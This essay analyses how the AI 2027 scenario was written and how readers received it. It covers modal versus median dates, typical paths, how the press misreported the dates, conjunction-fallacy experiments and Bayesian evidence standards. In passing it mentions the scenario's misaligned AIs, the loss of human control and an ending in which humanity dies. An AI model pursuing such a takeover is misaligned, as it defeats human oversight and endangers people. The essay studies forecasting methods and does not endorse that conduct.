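A participant in an online discussion of AI 2027 illustrated this with an image in which each pixel independently has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white. The single most likely image is completely black, because each pixel is more likely to be black than white. But an image of 10,000 pixels will almost always have between 4,950 and 5,250 black ones, so about half of it will be white.

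An all-black image is far more probable than any particular speckled one, by a factor of about 10 followed by 84 zeros. But there are so many more speckled images that together they have almost all of the probability. A *typical path* is like one of the speckled images: it has about as many surprises and delays as a path drawn at random from the forecaster's beliefs. The step-by-step mode is like the black image, because each pixel is likely but nobody should expect to see a whole image like it.

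AI 2027 did not strictly follow the step-by-step method, but its story may still lean towards the black image. *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls it "unrealistically smooth" and lists turns that real events might take, such as a terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, the fall of an important chief executive or drastic regulation. It adds that including a few such events would make the story more realistically strange, though each particular event would probably not occur.

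### Why the dates come out too early

Surprises can delay the timetable much more than they can speed it up. A lucky breakthrough can shorten a six-month stage by at most six months, but a war or a failed approach can lengthen it by years. This is why *Thoughts on AI 2027* links the step-by-step method to the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take.

For example, suppose that a technology has to pass through five independent stages, and that the length of each follows a *lognormal distribution*, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution is a common choice for quantities that can't be negative and are occasionally very large. If each stage has a median length of 6 months and a sigma (the standard deviation of the logarithm) of 0.8, it takes between 2.7 and 13.4 months about two-thirds of the time.

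The mode, or most likely value, of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by e to the power of minus sigma squared. For one stage this is 6 × 0.53, or about 3.2 months. A writer who gives every stage its most likely length will finish the story in about 16 months, but that is not the most likely total.

| How the forecaster arrives at a date | Months until the last stage is complete |
|---|---|
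| Adding the five most likely stage lengths | About 16 |
| Adding the five median stage lengths | 30 |
| Most likely length of the total | About 32 |
| Median length of the total | About 38 |
| Average length of the total | About 41 |

The last row is exact, because the average total is the sum of the stage averages, which are 8.3 months each. The total's full distribution has no simple formula, so the figures of 32 and 38 are approximations from a lognormal curve with the same average and spread as the total. A closer fit, which also matches the total's skew, changes both by less than about a month. Under either fit, the forecaster should give only about a 1% chance that all the stages finish within the 16 months her story allows.

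This result depends heavily on the stages being independent. If one common factor instead stretched or shrank all five by the same proportion, the total would have a median of 30 months and a mode of about 16, so adding the most likely lengths would give the correct mode. Real forecasts probably lie between these two cases. Lifland, for example, expects early automation of coding and fast progress afterwards to go together. But even with perfectly linked stages, the total would have about a 79% chance of exceeding 16 months.

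*Thoughts on AI 2027* puts the loss of human control at the end of 2027 in the modal story of AI 2027, and around 2030 or 2031 in the median story. Its author, Harms, predicted in April 2025 that people would look back and find the scenario too fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. This fits his prediction, although a slow first year could have other causes.

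### The exchange of October 2025

The difference between these two kinds of "mode" came up in October 2025, in the same online discussion as the pixel image. Lifland had written that AI 2027 was faster than its authors' medians but close to most of their modes. A commenter recalled hearing Kokotajlo use "mode" for repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, and pointed out that this method gives dates that are systematically too early, even compared with the true mode of the total. In the example above, it gives 16 months when the most likely total is about 32.

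Lifland answered that he meant only the timelines mode, the single most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive. This fits how the date was chosen, since it came from Kokotajlo's overall view and not from adding up the most likely length of each stage. The commenter's argument therefore doesn't show that 2027 was the wrong modal year, though it does apply to any part of the story that the authors built by choosing the most likely next event.

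For most of the scenario's other choices, Lifland said, "mode" is not well defined, because the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities and which earlier events one takes as given. He gave the AIs' goals as an example. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the AIs have a 30% chance of being well aligned and a 10% chance of having each of seven different unintended goals. If the forecaster compares all eight possibilities, good alignment is the most likely. If she first asks whether the AIs will be aligned or misaligned, misalignment is more likely, at 70%, and she then has to pick a goal that has only a 10% chance. The AI 2027 team first decided whether the AIs would be aligned, and then chose their goals.

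His other example is technical breakthroughs. Any given breakthrough is unlikely to arrive in any one month, so a writer who picks the likeliest event month by month may never include one, or may include it very late. The team instead judged that some breakthroughs would probably come before the superhuman coder and picked the candidates that seemed most likely, so neuralese and a memory shared between copies of the AI appear just before that milestone. Each was unlikely to arrive in that particular month, and Lifland thinks each may have had less than an even chance of arriving by then.

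These choices are defensible, but they leave the author a lot of freedom. Using different categories, an author with the same beliefs could have written a story about aligned AIs, or one with no breakthroughs, and called it the most likely with equal justification. Readers can judge whether something was "most likely" only if the author says what the alternatives were.

### Choosing a typical path

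The participant who described the pixels suggested a remedy from physics. Physicists learn nothing useful from the most likely position of every particle in a box of gas, so they work with quantities that summarise the whole box, such as its temperature. A forecaster can likewise decide which summary quantities matter, choose a likely or central value for each, and only then write a path that fits them. The participant's example was the number of breakthroughs by a certain date. Others might be the year of a milestone, the number of major political shocks, or whether the first very capable AIs are aligned.

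In the example with five lognormal stages, the step-by-step story gives each stage about three months. A forecaster who wants a typical path would instead start from the median total of 38 months and divide it into stages that vary about as much as random draws would. Stages of 2, 4, 6, 9 and 17 months are a good choice because they add up to 38 and include one quick stage, one long delay and some ordinary lengths in between. She can't know which stage will be the slow one, so she might assign the lengths at random and tell readers that she did.

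The method also works for dates other than the median. Suppose she wants to show the milestone arriving in her most likely year, which is earlier. A story in which nothing goes wrong would get there on time, but a more typical path to an early date would still include setbacks, offset by unusually quick progress elsewhere. A policymaker would have to prepare for different conditions on each path, even though the milestone date is the same.

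She has to choose the quantities together because they affect one another. For example, a war over Taiwan would change both the number of shocks and the supply of chips. She should also fix only a few. Fixing twenty independent quantities at their medians would again produce a strangely average story, because in a real future some of them will be very high or very low.

Adding surprises also makes a scenario less likely to come true exactly as written, even when it makes the scenario more typical of what the forecaster expects. Suppose there are three kinds of event, each with a 3% chance of happening every month. Over 33 months, she should expect about three events, and there is only about a 5% chance of none. But adding one event to a particular month makes the exact path about 32 times less probable than leaving it out, and adding three makes it more than 30,000 times less probable.

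Strange events also give critics more to criticize, as Lifland told AXRP. A critic can easily call an invented war or scandal far-fetched, but a story with too few such events is much harder to spot, because each quiet month looks reasonable on its own.

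## What readers take a scenario to claim

An author can choose a path carefully and still leave readers with the wrong idea of how likely it is. The builder from the kitchen example gave 10 May only a 3% chance, but a client who hears that her family will cook its first meal that day will probably write the date in her calendar. She takes his precision as a sign of confidence, which is usually reasonable, since someone who is unsure of a date tends to say "around the middle of May".

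A scenario's *stated likelihood* is how probable its author says it is. Its *implied likelihood* is how probable readers infer it is from everything else, including the title, the dates and the fact that there is only one story. The two differed greatly for AI 2027. Its authors said several times that they were uncertain, but many people still thought they had confidently predicted 2027.

### The signals in AI 2027

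The scenario's website contains signals of both kinds, often within a few lines of each other.

| Place | Suggests a confident prediction | Suggests uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A single year | Nothing |
| Opening lines | The story is the authors' "best guess" | A footnote: their median for AGI is later, and the story shows "something like our mode" |
| Statement of aims | "Our goal is predictive accuracy" | The story is "one of many possible futures" |
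| End of 2026 in the story | Exact figures for revenue, chips and electricity | A note that everything after this point is much less grounded |
| The committee's vote in late 2027 | A dated sequence of events | A note that uncertainty keeps growing, and that the authors explored many other branches |
| Paragraph added on 22 November 2025 | 2027 was the "most likely" year | The authors' medians were "somewhat longer" |

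People who never open the page may still see the title "AI 2027", which gives no sign of uncertainty. They will reasonably guess that the scenario predicts something important will happen in 2027.

"Best guess" is harder to interpret. It could mean that the story is more likely than not, that it is more likely than any other story of the same length, or just that it is the best the authors could do. The footnote attached to the phrase rules out the first meaning, at least for the date. In *AI 2027* as it first appeared, the front page explained the difference between the story's date and the authors' medians in this footnote, but didn't give the medians or the probability of the modal year. The footnote's phrase "somewhat longer" referred to gaps of about one year for Kokotajlo and about four for Lifland.

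The line about predictive accuracy is only a claim about what kind of text the scenario is. It comes straight after a denial that the scenario is a recommendation, and its footnote explains that some writers mix prediction with advice in the hope of bringing about what they describe. The authors say they are not doing this and hope their story won't come true. The line leaves open how accurate they expect the scenario to be, since people can aim for accuracy while being unsure of the outcome, as a weather forecaster does when announcing a 30% chance of rain.

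In the note at the end of 2026, the authors explain that they based the story up to that point largely on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AIs begin to speed up AI research, and the authors think the effects are much harder to predict. They estimate that events could move up to five times slower or faster than in the story, where AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks in about a year. At five times the speed this would take about ten weeks, and at a fifth of the speed it would take five years and end in the 2030s, even if it began on time.

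A scenario keeps the same narrative form even where its authors are less confident. *AI 2027* says that OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and that 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem in October 2027. Readers who skip the notes can't tell that the authors consider the part of the story with the second number much shakier than the part with the first, which they think is better grounded.

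The front page also describes Kokotajlo as a forecaster whose earlier predictions have held up well, and Lifland as first in a forecasting ranking. This is relevant, but a good forecasting record is mainly a reason to trust someone's probabilities, and the scenario is a story with hardly any probabilities in it. Readers could easily extend that trust to the story.

Some of the plainest disclaimers appeared elsewhere. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast, and answered "Sort of no". Kokotajlo wrote "We are highly uncertain, of course" when he posted *AI 2027* to an online forum. In a May 2025 interview, excerpted on the blog Ludditus, the columnist Ross Douthat asked him about "the future you see coming". Kokotajlo interrupted his account to add a disclaimer that this was only one scenario, that events could go faster or slower,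 and that his current guess was closer to 2028.

Footnotes and blog posts may be enough for readers familiar with modes and medians, but AI 2027 soon had a much larger audience. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, reports that the scenario and a rival essay, which expects AI's effects to be more gradual, both found far more readers than either team had expected. Kokotajlo later said in an online discussion that he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of the date. The AI 2027 team moved the point about the modal year from the footnote into the main text almost eight months after publication.

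### The headlines of January 2026

In late December 2025, AI Futures Project published a new model of AI timelines, which gave later dates than the story had. Several newspapers reported that the group had postponed the end of the world. In January the group responded by listing what it considered substantial errors, grouped by kind, and naming the publications that had made each one.

AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the business magazine Inc. and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were confident about 2027. It also complained that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old modal year with the new model's output at median settings, and that the Washington Post had also compared that year with Kokotajlo's new medians. Its third complaint was that these four papers had presented the default dates on the model's website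 as Kokotajlo's, although they came from Lifland's settings.

The complaint about Inc. is clearly fair. Sheridan (2026), in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, opens by saying that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the story, OpenBrain spends that month trying to align Agent-3. Superintelligence arrives around the end of the year, and humanity dies in only one of the two endings, in mid-2030. The article may have confused the story's dates with the month the story was published, April 2025. It also says that Kokotajlo now forecasts superintelligence for 2034, which looks like the third error too, though the group didn't list Inc. under it.

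The Guardian's article is probably the same as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, since the headlines are almost identical. The Irish Examiner version says that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. It also quotes Kokotajlo's statement that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published. The article gives readers the information they need, but only after telling them that an expert has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It also understates the point by saying that only some of the authors had longer timelines, when all of their medians were later than the story.

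The article then says that the group now expects autonomous coding in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". The second complaint is right here, and the invented forecaster from the first section shows why the comparison fails. Her most likely year was 2027 and her median was the end of 2028. If she published the first figure this year and the second next year without changing her mind, a journalist who subtracted one from the other would report a delay of almost two years.

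The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly describes 2027 as the most likely year, but then makes the same comparison. In one sentence it reports "about a three-year delay" and a new date of 2034 for superintelligence, seven years later than in the story. Kokotajlo had moved to later dates, but his median for AGI had shifted by only about two and a half years since publication.

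AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame. It called the comparison of modes with medians wrong "but tricky", because it hadn't reported its new mode or its old medians "very prominently". It published a table of both and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default. It also said that readers other than journalists had been confused.

This division of responsibility seems fair. No footnote could have prevented a reporter from wrongly dating the apocalypse to April 2027. But in early January, a reporter who wanted to compare like with like would have had to search for the old medians, while the old modal year was in the title. The two articles that included the words "most likely" still made the faulty comparison, so that caveat evidently wasn't enough. Readers can easily take "most likely year" to mean "the year when it will probably happen".

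A commenter under the group's post pointed to earlier writing on this problem from American intelligence. In 1951 analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If they had used a number, they would have seen at once that they disagreed about how likely the attack was.

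### Why a detailed story can seem likely

The press coverage shows that readers can misjudge what an author believes. Several psychological experiments suggest that reading a story can also change readers' own beliefs, although none of the experiments described here used a scenario about AI.

The best-known study was published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1983. In the summer of 1982, they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations that year. The extra condition can't make the second event more likely than the first, yet the typical estimate was about 0.47% for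 the invasion and suspension together and about 0.14% for the suspension alone. These figures are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.

Tversky and Kahneman called this error the *conjunction fallacy*. The invasion makes the break in relations easier to believe because it supplies a cause. Scenario writers add such causes all the time. A leaked memo explains why the government steps in, and a stolen model explains why the race speeds up. Each added cause makes the next event more convincing but lowers the probability of the whole story.

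The experiment does not show, however, that the people who read about Poland were misled. No participant saw both questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Those who saw the shorter question may have given too low an estimate because they did not think of an invasion. In that case, the longer question reminded its readers of a real route to the outcome. A scenario about AI could help its readers in the same way. If someone gives superintelligence this decade almost no chance because they can't imagine how it would come about, a plausible route is a good reason to raise the estimate.

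Other experiments make it harder to apply this generous reading to every case. Shortly before the American presidential election of 1976, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory did. They had learned nothing new about the voters, and the exercise can't have revealed an overlooked possibility, because everyone knew that either man could win. Carroll published the result in 1978, together with a similar one about a college football team's coming season.

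In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported that people who had imagined themselves being arrested, or winning a contest, rated those events as more likely to happen to them. They also tested the effect of imagining on behavior. Volunteers went door to door in Tempe, Arizona, describing the advantages of cable television to some residents and asking others to imagine enjoying them. When the cable company later offered subscriptions, about 47% of those who had imagined the advantages signed up, compared with about 20% of those who had only heard them described. The result shows how strong the effect of imagining can be, but it measures a decision rather than a forecast. Imagining may have made people want cable television without changing how likely they thought any event was.

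Imagining an event can make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues, including Cialdini, asked students to imagine catching a disease. This made the disease seem more likely when its symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and less likely when they were vague, such as an inflamed liver. AI 2027 may have both effects. Its early part, in which office software bungles its tasks, may make readers too confident, and its ending, in which an AI covers the prairies in factories, may make some readers give the forecast less credit than it deserves. All three of the news articles quote Marcus calling the scenario's conclusions "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", which is consistent with the second effect.

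The closest evidence on how experts respond to reading a forecast comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book on how well specialists predict politics. It describes experiments in which experts judged how likely Canada was to hold together or break up. After working through detailed scenarios for the various outcomes, they raised the probabilities of many of them, until the total came to well over 100%, even though only one of the outcomes could happen. The effect was larger among experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many different ideas, than among hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but their willingness to entertain possibilities seems to have made them easier to persuade with stories.

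Tetlock could see the error because his experts estimated the probabilities of several outcomes and he could add them up. Someone who reads a single scenario might overestimate its probability just as much and never notice, because they have no other estimates to add to it. One way to check is to estimate the probabilities of the alternatives with equal care before settling on a number.

It is unclear how much of this applies to AI 2027. Most of the experiments used a sentence or a few minutes of imagining, whereas the scenario is long, contains arguments, and attracts many readers who already have opinions about it. A direct test would give one group the scenario, another only the authors' probability forecasts, and a third both, with the forecasts at the top. Each group would estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and guess the authors' estimate. Comparing the answers would show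 whether the story changes readers' own beliefs, misleads them about the authors' beliefs, or both.

### Is the concreteness worth it?

These results support what critics of AI 2027 have said from the start, that a single detailed story gives a false impression of confidence and that caveats don't remove it, because people remember the story and forget the caveats. One commenter in an online discussion of the title, unsure what bothered them about it, suggested as one possibility that a detailed description adds narrative force without adding enough information. On this view, the scenario could mislead readers even if every sentence in it were honest.

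Scenario writers reply that vague claims have drawbacks too. A forecaster who predicts that AI will be "transformative" and "create security challenges" can hold inconsistent beliefs for years without noticing. Once she has to say who steals the model, in which month, and what the government does next, she finds out which steps she has never thought about. *AI 2027* makes this case in its introduction, saying that describing the whole picture raised questions and connections the team had missed. It adds that specific predictions let people check years later who was right.

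Critics can also correct a concrete claim more easily than a vague one, such as a mention of "intense competition". The scenario put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, and Harms objected that the real companies were much closer together. In the comments under *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one of the people who ran the project's wargames replied that the race now looked more neck-and-neck to them too, and that they had moved away from this part of the scenario. They still thought the lead was a reasonable guess, because one company might pull a couple of months ahead again.

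Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different people. A scenario helps the people who write it and readers who argue with it step by step, while the drawbacks affect people who skim it or learn of it from a headline. The objection is therefore stronger for a scenario with a mass audience than for one that circulates among specialists. AI 2027 reached a mass audience, including officials. According to the Irish Examiner, the American vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to it in an interview.

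Most of the damage comes from readers not knowing how the author chose the story, so the objection doesn't show that authors should avoid concrete stories. One of the scenario's authors argued in an online discussion that writing about the modal year is fine if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the writers are transparent about doing so. AI 2027 meets the first condition if Alexander's description of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario" is about right, but the transparency condition is harder to meet.

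### What a transparent author discloses

A reader needs five pieces of information to judge how much weight to give a scenario. The table scores AI 2027 on what its website offered at publication, excluding blog posts, interviews and later clarifications.

| What to disclose | What AI 2027 offered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Why the authors chose this path | "Best guess", "something like our mode", the method of writing, and a separate reason for the second ending | Mostly disclosed |
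| The probability of the region | A range for the speed of progress in 2027, with no probability attached | Barely disclosed |
| The median beside the mode | A footnote saying that the median was later, without dates | Partly disclosed |
| Which details are arbitrary | Scattered notes, on the fictional company and the AIs' goals for example | Partly disclosed |
| The nearest rejected alternatives | A second ending and a mention of "many other" branches | Barely disclosed |

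The first score would be higher if the site had explained the date fully. It left out that the year had begun as Kokotajlo's median and that changing it would have been a lot of work. Alexander explained this briefly on his own blog on launch day, so the team wasn't hiding it, but someone who read only the scenario would think the authors had picked 2027 purely as their mode. The site was clearer that the authors did not expect the second ending.

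One sentence is sometimes enough to tell readers whether a scenario is a prediction. The group's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a proposal for developing superintelligence slowly and openly. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, explain that it is "not a prediction of what will happen". Readers need that explanation because this title also includes a year, which could make the scenario look like a prediction.

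The most important omission is how probable the scenario's claims are. The scenario says that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster, but "plausibly" could mean a 50% range or a 95% one. It also gives no probability that the core claims would all hold, for instance that companies automate AI research within a few years, that the resulting AIs are misaligned, and that a race keeps developers from stopping. A reader deciding whether to prepare for this kind of future needs that probability more than the probability of any particular year.

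Giving the median beside the mode is much easier, because the authors already had both. In November 2025 they added a paragraph that compared the two where everyone would see it and linked to their latest forecasts, but it said "somewhat longer" instead of giving dates. The clarification of January 2026 put modal years and medians into one table. If that table had been on the front page in April 2025, the newspapers would have had the right figures to compare.

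AI 2027 handled arbitrary details better than most stories could. It told readers that OpenBrain is fictional and that the AIs' goals are one specific hypothesis among several, and it discussed what might happen without neuralese. But these remarks are spread over a very long text, and nothing on the site separates the details the authors would be willing to replace from the claims they would defend. Marcus's list of eight conditions mixed the two, and he might have written it differently if the authors had marked which was which.

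The rejected alternatives are useful because they show what the chosen path narrowly beat. The AI 2027 team said it had explored many branches and wasn't attached to this one, but the only full alternative it published was the slowdown ending. That ending begins in late 2027, so it shares the main scenario's early date and the fast progress up to that point. AI 2027 also offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario and names three existing ones that would have qualified, including *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. This helps readers find other people's scenarios, but it doesn't show which alternative the team nearly wrote or how much less likely the team thought it was.

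In April 2025 the team already knew enough to supply much of the missing information in one paragraph under the title. It could have said that 2027 was the lead author's median when work began and was still the year he thought most likely, that the authors' medians for a superhuman coder now ran from 2028 to 2030, and that the same story set a year later would have had nearly the same message. It could also have said that the company, the votes and the weapon were illustrations. Giving a probability for the region would have taken more thought, because the authors would have had to decide which claims were core and estimate the chance that all of them were true. They didn't give one, so Marcus was free to supply his own.

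## How much evidence each kind of claim needs

Marcus thinks AI 2027 lacks evidence, and its authors think they supplied a good deal. They disagree partly because they aren't always arguing about the same claim. An author can claim that something could happen or that it probably will, and these claims need different standards of proof.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

The weakest claim an author can make is that the path is *coherent*, meaning that each event could follow from the ones before it. To support this, she needs a believable mechanism for each step, and people who have searched for gaps, as reviewers and tabletop players did for AI 2027. The claim is wrong if the path contains a contradiction, such as the builder's crew fitting the cabinets a week before they are delivered, or a company training its model on more chips than exist. An unlikely path can still be coherent.

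A stronger claim is that the region has a *non-negligible* probability, perhaps 5%, though the threshold depends on what is at stake. This claim needs evidence that no necessary step is close to impossible once the earlier ones have happened. It also helps if several informed forecasters take the region seriously. A critic can refute the claim by showing that one necessary step is nearly impossible, or by using realistic conditional probabilities to show that the whole region's probability is far below 5%. Marcus attempted the second with his figure of one in 25 billion.

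Next, an author might claim that the region is more likely than its *main rivals*. For AI 2027, these include the same events ten years later, and the gradual change that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. A good argument for the region is no longer enough, because it may support a rival just as well. The author needs evidence that we would be more likely to see in the region than in the rival. Without it, the author has no grounds to rank the region above a rival that started out at least as likely.

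It is harder to show that a region is likelier than *any other region of equal width*. The author has to consider even futures that nobody has written about, because a single likelier region of the same width would make the claim false. This is manageable for dates, since she can compare one year with every other year. But there is no natural way to measure width for politics or the goals of AIs, which is the difficulty Lifland raised about the word "mode". Even if the claim is true, the region may still be very improbable, as the most likely day for finishing a kitchen usually is.

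The strongest of the five claims is that the region is *more likely than not*. The region's probability must exceed that of all other futures combined, including those nobody has thought of. A critic can refute the claim by showing that the alternatives together have a probability of at least half, without naming any single alternative that is more likely.

One forecaster can make several of these claims from the same beliefs. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, splits Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI by American presidential term. The forecast gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to all later ones. Kokotajlo can therefore say that AGI is more likely to arrive in the next term than in any other, although the chance of that is below 50%. He can say "more likely than not" about a longer period, such as any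 time before the next term ends, which has a 63% chance.

The AI 2027 team called its story a best guess but never claimed that 2027 was more likely than not. Supporting that claim therefore takes evidence that the story is more than just possible, but not proof that it will probably come true.

### How evidence changes the odds

Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should move a forecaster. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't:

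odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the region is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a forecaster gives a region a 1% chance and wants to know what evidence would raise it to 40%. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99, and a 40% chance means odds of 2 to 3. Dividing 2/3 by 1/99 gives 66, so she needs evidence that is 66 times likelier if the future falls in the region than if it doesn't. Observing an event that has a 66% chance inside the region and a 1% chance outside it would be enough.

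Evidence can also be measured in *bits*, where each bit doubles the odds. She needs about 6 bits to reach 40%, because six doublings multiply the odds by 64. Getting from there to an even chance takes only another factor of 1.5, or about half a bit. If she had started at one in 10,000, she would have needed a factor of about 100 just to reach 1%. Most of the evidence for a narrow region is therefore needed to make it a serious candidate.

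By the same rule, her probability should fall when an expected sign fails to appear. If a sign had an 80% chance of appearing by now in her region and a 40% chance otherwise, its absence is three times as likely outside the region (60% against 20%). Her probability should then fall from 40% to about 18%.

### Evidence that fits the rivals too

If an event is equally likely under a scenario and its rivals, the likelihood ratio is 1 and observing the event doesn't change the odds between them. This is easy to forget when the event is striking and fits the scenario well.

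Suppose a forecaster gives a fast scenario a 20% chance, a slower version of the same story 40%, and a future in which AI stays an ordinary technology 40%. AI systems then make a leap that had a 90% chance in both the fast and the slow versions, but a 10% chance if AI stays ordinary. Her probabilities become about 31% for the fast version, 62% for the slow one and 7% for ordinary AI. The leap is strong evidence against ordinary AI, but the slow version remains twice as likely as the fast one.

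Many facts in the debate over AI fit more than one forecast. Sarma and colleagues discuss whether more computing power and data will be enough to reach AGI or developers need fundamentally new ideas. People on both sides expect test scores to keep rising, so another record score hardly helps either side. Testing whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle genuinely unfamiliar problems would be more useful. Productivity statistics are ambiguous too. American manufacturing became measurably more productive only two to four decades after it began to adopt electricity, so weak growth today fits both a slow technology and the early years of a transformation.

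Three of the writers of *AI 2027* and both writers of *AI as Normal Technology* set out what they agree on in a joint article for Asterisk. They accept that AI could keep failing at routine real-world tasks through 2029 and still have an economic impact comparable to the internet's. Evidence of such failures or of enormous AI revenues can therefore do little to settle the dispute between them.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says the group's biggest disagreement with Kapoor and Narayanan is whether, within two to ten years, AI will start improving itself in a loop that makes their estimates of its limits irrelevant. Evidence about that loop could help decide between the two views, but it is hard to collect. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies may automate more and more of their research just to keep progress at its present speed. The share of research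 done by AI therefore matters less than whether results arrive faster. Researchers' own impressions of their speed are unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers were 19% slower when they used the AI tools of the time, but believed they had been 20% faster.

It helps if forecasters name the decisive evidence before they see it. A commenter in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls Narayanan saying in an interview that he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Having said this, he can't easily claim later that he expected such an assistant all along.

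### Counting one trend five times

Forecasters often support a scenario with several trends that point the same way. Suppose a forecaster cites growth in AI spending, the computing power used for training, test scores, the length of tasks that AIs can finish, and the number of experts who expect AGI soon. She judges that each trend is 2.3 times as likely if her scenario is true as if it is false. Multiplying the five factors gives about 64, which would raise her probability for the scenario from 1% to almost 40%.

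The forecaster can multiply the factors for the five trends only if the trends are independent once we know whether the outcome falls in her region. But more spending buys more computing power, which raises both test scores and task lengths, and experts change their minds when they see the results. If all five trends reflected one underlying fact, their combined factor would be 2.3, and her probability would be about 2%. The right answer is probably between that and the result of multiplying all five factors. For each new trend, she should ask how much likelier it is in her region *given the trends she has already counted*. Rising test scores, for example, are less surprising on any view once she knows how fast computing power has grown.

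Sarma and colleagues call computing power, test scores and task lengths "independent trend lines", and say that confidence should increase when the three agree. They also warn that AI companies' forecasts and investments reinforce each other, and that forecasters and laboratories share social networks, which can lead them to make the same errors. The warning also seems to apply to the trend lines, since the same companies and investments drive all three.

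Opinions can overlap, as trends can. Alexander publishes his own timelines in *My AI Opinions*, but explains that he mostly defers to AI Futures Project's current ones and leans towards Lifland's later dates. Treating his forecast and Lifland's as separate evidence would therefore count much of Lifland's reasoning twice. This overlap is hard to remove. A commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* couldn't fully separate their own view from other people's, because they had formed it by talking to so many people.

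### Why consider this possibility at all?

Yudkowsky argues that a hypothesis needs evidence before anyone singles it out for attention. In *Privileging the Hypothesis*, he imagines a murder in a town of a million people, with no fingerprints and no witnesses. A detective suggests that the police consider Mortimer Q. Snodgrass, since it could have been him. Even treating Snodgrass as a possible suspect requires evidence that the detective doesn't have. Raising a suspect's probability from one in a million to one in ten takes about 17 bits of evidence, while raising it from one in ten to an even chance takes only about three more.

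In a variation, three detectives each name a personal enemy, and the three enemies have brown, black and blonde hair. A witness then reports that a brown-haired person left the scene, and the police conclude that Snodgrass, the brown-haired enemy, is guilty. If a quarter of the town has brown hair, the report raises the chance that he is guilty only from one in a million to one in 250,000. Readers can make the same mistake with scenarios. If they know only AI 2027 and an essay that predicts gradual change, any surprisingly fast progress will look like confirmation of AI 2027, even though it also fits countless fast futures that nobody has described.

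Yudkowsky also warns against using uncertainty about a whole range of possibilities to support a favourite one. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so it could arrive in 2027, but that ignorance is no more reason to pick 2027 than 2029 or 2041.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Burdensome Details*, argues that every part of a story needs its own evidence. If a story about a slide into nanotechnological war begins with China rejecting an arms-control agreement, he asks why it should be China. Evidence for one part doesn't support the rest. Good evidence that AI will speed up AI research, for example, doesn't show that China will steal a model in February 2027. The short entry *Burdensome details* adds that an author can sum the probabilities of all the possibilities she leaves open. If she predicts that a model will be stolen but doesn't say by whom, the probability of her forecast includes theft by any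 possible thief.

Scenarios may still be defensible, even though any concrete story has to single something out. A commenter under *Burdensome Details* replied that people who offer detailed scenarios usually mean that "something like this will happen". The novel *Frankenstein* has almost no chance of coming true as written, yet it makes the danger of reckless experiments far clearer than a general warning does. On this view, a scenario should be compared with equally detailed rivals, not with a vague alternative such as "it will take longer".

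An author who offers a committee vote as an illustration doesn't need evidence for the count. But comparing a scenario with an equally detailed rival can show only that one is likelier than the other, and both could have a one-in-a-million chance. Such rivals are also scarce. *AI as Normal Technology* isn't a dated story, so a reader would have to invent months and characters for it before making the comparison. It is easier to reduce *AI 2027* to its core claims and compare the range of futures that fit them with the range that fits *AI as Normal Technology*.

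The author still has to say why she chose this region over the others, but by Yudkowsky's standard the reason can be fairly weak. His detective may name Snodgrass as a suspect because of hearsay that no court would admit, as long as he heard it before he spoke. An experienced forecaster's considered median is at least as good a reason to look closely at a year, though it falls far short of showing that the year is likely.

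### Where the starting probability comes from

Whether a region needs 6 bits of evidence or 2 depends on its *prior*, the probability it had before the evidence. A prior can come from a *base rate*, which is how often something happens in a *reference class* of similar cases. Nobody has built AGI, so forecasters have to decide which cases are similar to it.

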